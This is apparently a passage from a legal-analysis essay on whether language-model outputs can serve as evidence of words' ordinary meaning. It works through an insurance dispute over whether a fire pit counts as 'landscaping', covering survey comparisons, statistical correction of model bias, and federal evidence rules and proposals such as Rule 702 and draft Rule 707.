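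Agreement on methods helped surveys gain this acceptance. An expert has to identify the right consumers, decide how to show them the product, put the questions in a sensible order and include a control. The control measures how many people would give the same answer for reasons unrelated to the disputed name. Suppose 30% of shoppers who see the defendant's package think the plaintiff made it, and 12% of shoppers who see the same package with a different name think so too. Only the difference of 18 percentage points is evidence that the name confuses people.

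The opposing side can examine a survey's questions and data, and often hires an expert to criticize them. In a 2002 dispute between two makers of nonprescription medicines, a federal appeals court considered in detail whether the survey's questions had led people toward an answer. Courts also consider matters that no survey can measure, such as the defendant's good faith, so even a good survey doesn't decide the case. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite a study in which survey evidence or proof of actual confusion improved a party's odds of winning only slightly.

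A study of language models could copy much of this. An expert would specify the models, the prompts, the number of runs and the statistics. The other side's lawyer could then ask why the expert chose Claude 4 Opus over OpenAI's o3, or why the prompt said "plaintiff" instead of the person's name. But experts haven't agreed on acceptable answers to these questions, and there is no standard control.

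A more basic difference is that the people in a trademark survey belong to the public whose understanding matters. A language model does not, so the expert must also prove that its answers match the public's. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that models might match survey answers better than dictionaries or corpus searches do, but add that no experiment could prove that a method finds the correct legal meaning, because no independent record of that meaning exists to check against.

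### A protocol for a model study

Suppose an insurance policy covers "landscaping", and a homeowner and her insurer disagree about whether that includes building a sunken fire pit. Existing proposals and practices can be combined into a protocol for such a case.

1. State the legal question and whose understanding counts. Here the question might be whether people who buy home insurance would expect this clause to cover a fire pit. Trademark experts make the same decision when they define the relevant market.

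2. Fix the models, prompts, settings and scoring before anyone sees a result. Miller recommends a preregistered plan, which means one that the researcher files in advance, and a standard choice of models. The plan should name exact versions, preferably including an open model.

3. Run several wordings many times each, in separate sessions. Newsom recommended trying different prompts in *Snell*, and he opened a new chat for each query in *Deleon*. Miller also recommends large batches and warns about conversational memory, the earlier messages that can influence a chatbot's next answer. Controls could include jobs with obvious answers, such as planting a hedge and replacing a kitchen sink, and versions of the question that change only a party's name.

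4. Put the same questions to a new sample of people. Engel and McAdams checked GPT against Tobia's published survey, but a model may already have learned published results.

5. Disclose the plan, every prompt and every answer, including those that hurt the party's case. Newsom published his queries, and Miller recommends exporting the results so that others can verify them. A plan filed in advance also makes prompt shopping easier to detect.

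6. Let the other side rerun the study, propose different wordings and question the person who designed it. Grimmelmann and colleagues call this adversarial testing.

Miller recommends both large batches and the lowest temperature, but these can conflict because a thousand runs at temperature zero will mostly repeat one answer. An expert who wants to report the share of "yes" answers should use a temperature of 1, while a low temperature makes more sense for producing a definition that others can reproduce.

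Even at temperature zero, a model's definition may not be fully reproducible. Miller asked an OpenAI model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" twice at that setting, and only the second answer included "arranging outdoor furniture". The difference in wording is small, but the second answer could better support a homeowner who argues that adding a fire pit or trampoline is landscaping.

### A narrow margin around the wrong number

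Suppose that in the fire pit case, 38% of a random sample of 200 people say that the work is landscaping. The expert also runs a model 1,000 times, and 90% of its answers are "yes". The usual margin of error, twice the typical sampling error, is about 7 percentage points for the survey and 2 for the model. The survey therefore suggests that between 31% and 45% of the public would say "yes", while the model's range is 88% to 92%. A judge who saw only the two margins might prefer the model's figure because it looks more than three times as precise.

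But the two margins measure different things. The 200 people are a sample of the public, so their margin indicates how far the result might be from what the entire public would say. The margin for the 1,000 answers indicates only how far the result might be from this model's long-run average on the same prompt. A million runs would reduce that margin to 0.06 points, and the result would still be about 90% even if nobody in the country considered a fire pit landscaping.

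The survey's margin leaves out any bias from a leading question, and the model's leaves out the main uncertainty, the gap between the model and the public, which is 52 points in this example.

### Correcting the model with human answers

If the expert had no survey about fire pits, they could estimate the model's error from human answers to similar questions. Suppose the expert has both human and model answers about 20 other garden jobs, such as laying a patio, digging a pond and putting up a swing set, and the model's share of "yes" answers is on average 45 points higher than people's. Subtracting 45 points from the model's 90% for the fire pit gives a corrected estimate of 45%, much closer to the survey's 38%.

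The corrected estimate needs a new margin, because the model's error won't be the same for every job. It might be 30 points for a patio and 60 for a swing set. If *s* is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they vary, and *k* is the number of similar questions, the margin for one new question is roughly

2.1 × s × √(1 + 1/k)

With a standard deviation of 12 points and 20 questions, the margin is about 26 points, up from the model's original 2. The corrected estimate is then 45%, with a range of 19% to 71%, so the court can't tell whether most people would say "yes".

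Running the model more times would hardly change this. Adding similar questions wouldn't help much either, because the margin can't fall much below twice the standard deviation, or 24 points. The expert would need a model whose errors were more consistent. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the margin would be about 11, which could be useful to a court. A model with a large but consistent error can therefore be better evidence than one that is closer on average but less consistent.

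Subtracting a fixed number is also crude. If the model said "yes" 30% of the time about another job, the corrected figure would be −15%. Fitting a line to the human and model answers, like the GPT-4 line derived from Purushothama and colleagues' figures, usually works better. But it has the same basic weakness, because the public's answer to a new question could still fall far from the line.

The correction fails completely if the disputed question is not like the others. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite a study of privacy policies in which a model's success on one legal question did not predict its success on others, even within a very narrow area. People may also litigate mainly unusual cases, so testing the model on ordinary garden jobs could make it look more predictable than it is on questions that reach court.

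The correction fails less visibly if the model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Suppose the model said "yes" 90% of the time for each of the 20 jobs, and people said "yes" 45% of the time on average. The corrected estimate for any new job would then be 45%, whether the job was planting roses or pouring a concrete driveway. That number would come entirely from the human answers about other jobs.

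An expert could also choose the similar questions after seeing which ones produced a helpful correction, so the plan should list them in advance. The human answers must not have been in the model's training data, since the model's errors on them would then be smaller than on a new question. A correction calculated for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Nobody can directly calculate a correction for old statutes, because their first readers can't be surveyed.

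### Rules for evidence that a party offers

If the homeowner hires an expert to run this study for a federal trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. Her lawyer must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or judge, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that can help a judge assess reliability, including whether anyone has tested the method, what its error rate is, and whether other experts accept it.

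The 90% figure would probably fail on its own, because the expert couldn't give its error rate as a measure of public opinion. The comparison with 20 similar jobs would provide that error rate. The judge could then find the method sound but the estimate too imprecise to help, since a range of 19% to 71% supports neither side.

An expert who relies on a model can also expect to be cross-examined about it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* described a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

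The outcome is less clear if no expert testifies. The homeowner might tell the jury that she asked ChatGPT and it answered that a fire pit is landscaping. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a more alarming example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

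The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal evidence rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Its draft, published in August 2025, would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert.

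The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not send it out for further comment. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would require the party offering the evidence to notify the other side. An expert would ordinarily also have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

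The draft's explanatory note would suit a study of ordinary meaning fairly well. It tells courts to consider whether the training data represents the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output. It also says courts should usually reject a system if nobody can explain how it reached its result. Language models would often have trouble meeting that requirement, but the note allows an expert to overcome it with evidence of a low error rate.

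None of this is law, and it may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technical experts in the fall, partly to decide whether it needed a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

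Bellin instead proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and the same would then apply to what a chatbot told them, with exceptions for more trustworthy statements. The committee thought the existing hearsay rule probably didn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model. Bellin's proposal partly avoids this objection by using the hearsay exceptions to sort reliable outputs from unreliable ones. An expert could presumably still rely on a validated model study, because Rule 703 lets experts use hearsay if others in their field would reasonably rely on that kind of evidence.

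### Rules for the judge's own query

These evidence rules apply only to what a party presents. If the judge in the fire pit case consults a chatbot in chambers, there is no witness to screen under Rule 702, and no party has to prove that the output is reliable.

| Rule or guidance | Expert presents a model study | Party offers a model's output without an expert | Judge privately asks a model |
|---|---|---|---|
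| Rule 702 | Applies | Unclear | Does not apply |
| Revised draft of Rule 707 | Leaves this to Rule 702 | Would apply to expert-like output | Would not apply |
| Bellin's hearsay proposal | Would apply, with exceptions | Would apply, with exceptions | Would not apply |
| Judicial conduct rules | Do not screen the evidence | Do not screen the evidence | Restrict independent research into the facts |
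| A court's own AI policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Can apply |

The rules also leave a gap for questions about statutes, because judges generally don't hear expert testimony about what a statute means. A party could put a language-model study of "vehicle" or "because of" in its brief, and neither Rule 702 nor draft Rule 707 would require a reliability test. The other side could at least criticize the study in its reply, which it can't do when a judge queries a model and never mentions it.

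Courts are still working out policies. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee of 18 members on November 24 to develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI in the state's courts. The committee's tasks include protecting confidential information, recommending training and preserving judicial independence. The announcement does not address whether a judge may ask a model what a word means, or whether a judge who does so must tell the parties. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reports that three judges at a legal software company's conference discussed where disclosure rules fall short and which responsibilities a judge should never delegate.

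A judge doesn't need new rules to get evidence from a model. The judge could tell the parties which question and models are under consideration, invite them to suggest other wordings, and let both sides respond to the results. For a disputed fact in a federal trial, Rule 706 already lets a judge appoint an expert, whom both sides can question. Either course would take longer than typing a question into ChatGPT, but the parties could find mistakes before the court relied on the answer.

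### What does the model add?

A problem with the protocol is that the expert must ask people about the fire pit anyway, so the court could just use their answers. In the example, the survey alone gives 38% with a margin of error of 7 points, and adding the model's 90% doesn't make that estimate more accurate.

A model could add a little if it predicted individual answers. The expert would give it each respondent's age, experience of home ownership and so on, compare its predictions with what the 200 people said, and use the errors to correct predictions for a larger population. The benefit depends on the correlation between the predictions and the real answers. With a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers would be worth about as much as 220:

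200 / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 220

It would usually be simpler to ask another 20 people.

Using similar questions avoids a new survey for each dispute, but the first case would be expensive. Twenty questions with 200 answers each require 4,000 answers, compared with 200 for a direct survey about the fire pit. Asking each person several questions would reduce recruitment costs, but the expense is still justified only if many later cases can use the same human answers.

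That could happen with standard insurance clauses, which appear in many policies and lead to many small disputes. A university or court system could collect human answers about a few hundred situations, test each new model on them and publish the errors. Parties could then get a rough estimate for a new situation, with a realistic margin of error, at almost no cost. Someone would have to repeat some of the surveys from time to time, because both the models and people's use of words change.

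Grimmelmann and colleagues are most optimistic about routine work with right answers to test against. For example, a model could search contracts for clauses on where the parties must sue, or flag lease terms known to be invalid. Success at these tasks is much easier to verify than a claim about how the public understands "landscaping".

Models are also useful for pilot tests. Before paying for a survey, an expert could try 50 versions of the question on a model and look for ones that change the answer. The expert could also use Miller's method to generate many definitions of a term and sort them in two rounds, first using simple facts and then some of the surrounding text. The patterns might reveal an issue that both sides had missed, such as whether landscaping must involve plants. The survey could then test whether that issue matters to people, so an error by the model would waste some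 time but wouldn't mislead the court.

The hardest case is a party who can't afford a survey. A homeowner disputing a $4,000 claim won't pay an expert to interview 200 people, and her insurer may have its own survey. A model could help her find weaknesses in the insurer's questions or decide whether the case is worth pursuing. The model's answer would still be weak evidence of what the public thinks, and if something like the revised Rule 707 took effect, she would ordinarily need an expert to present it in federal court. A public set of human answers would help her more than free access to a chatbot, because she could use it to show how often the model had been wrong about similar claims.
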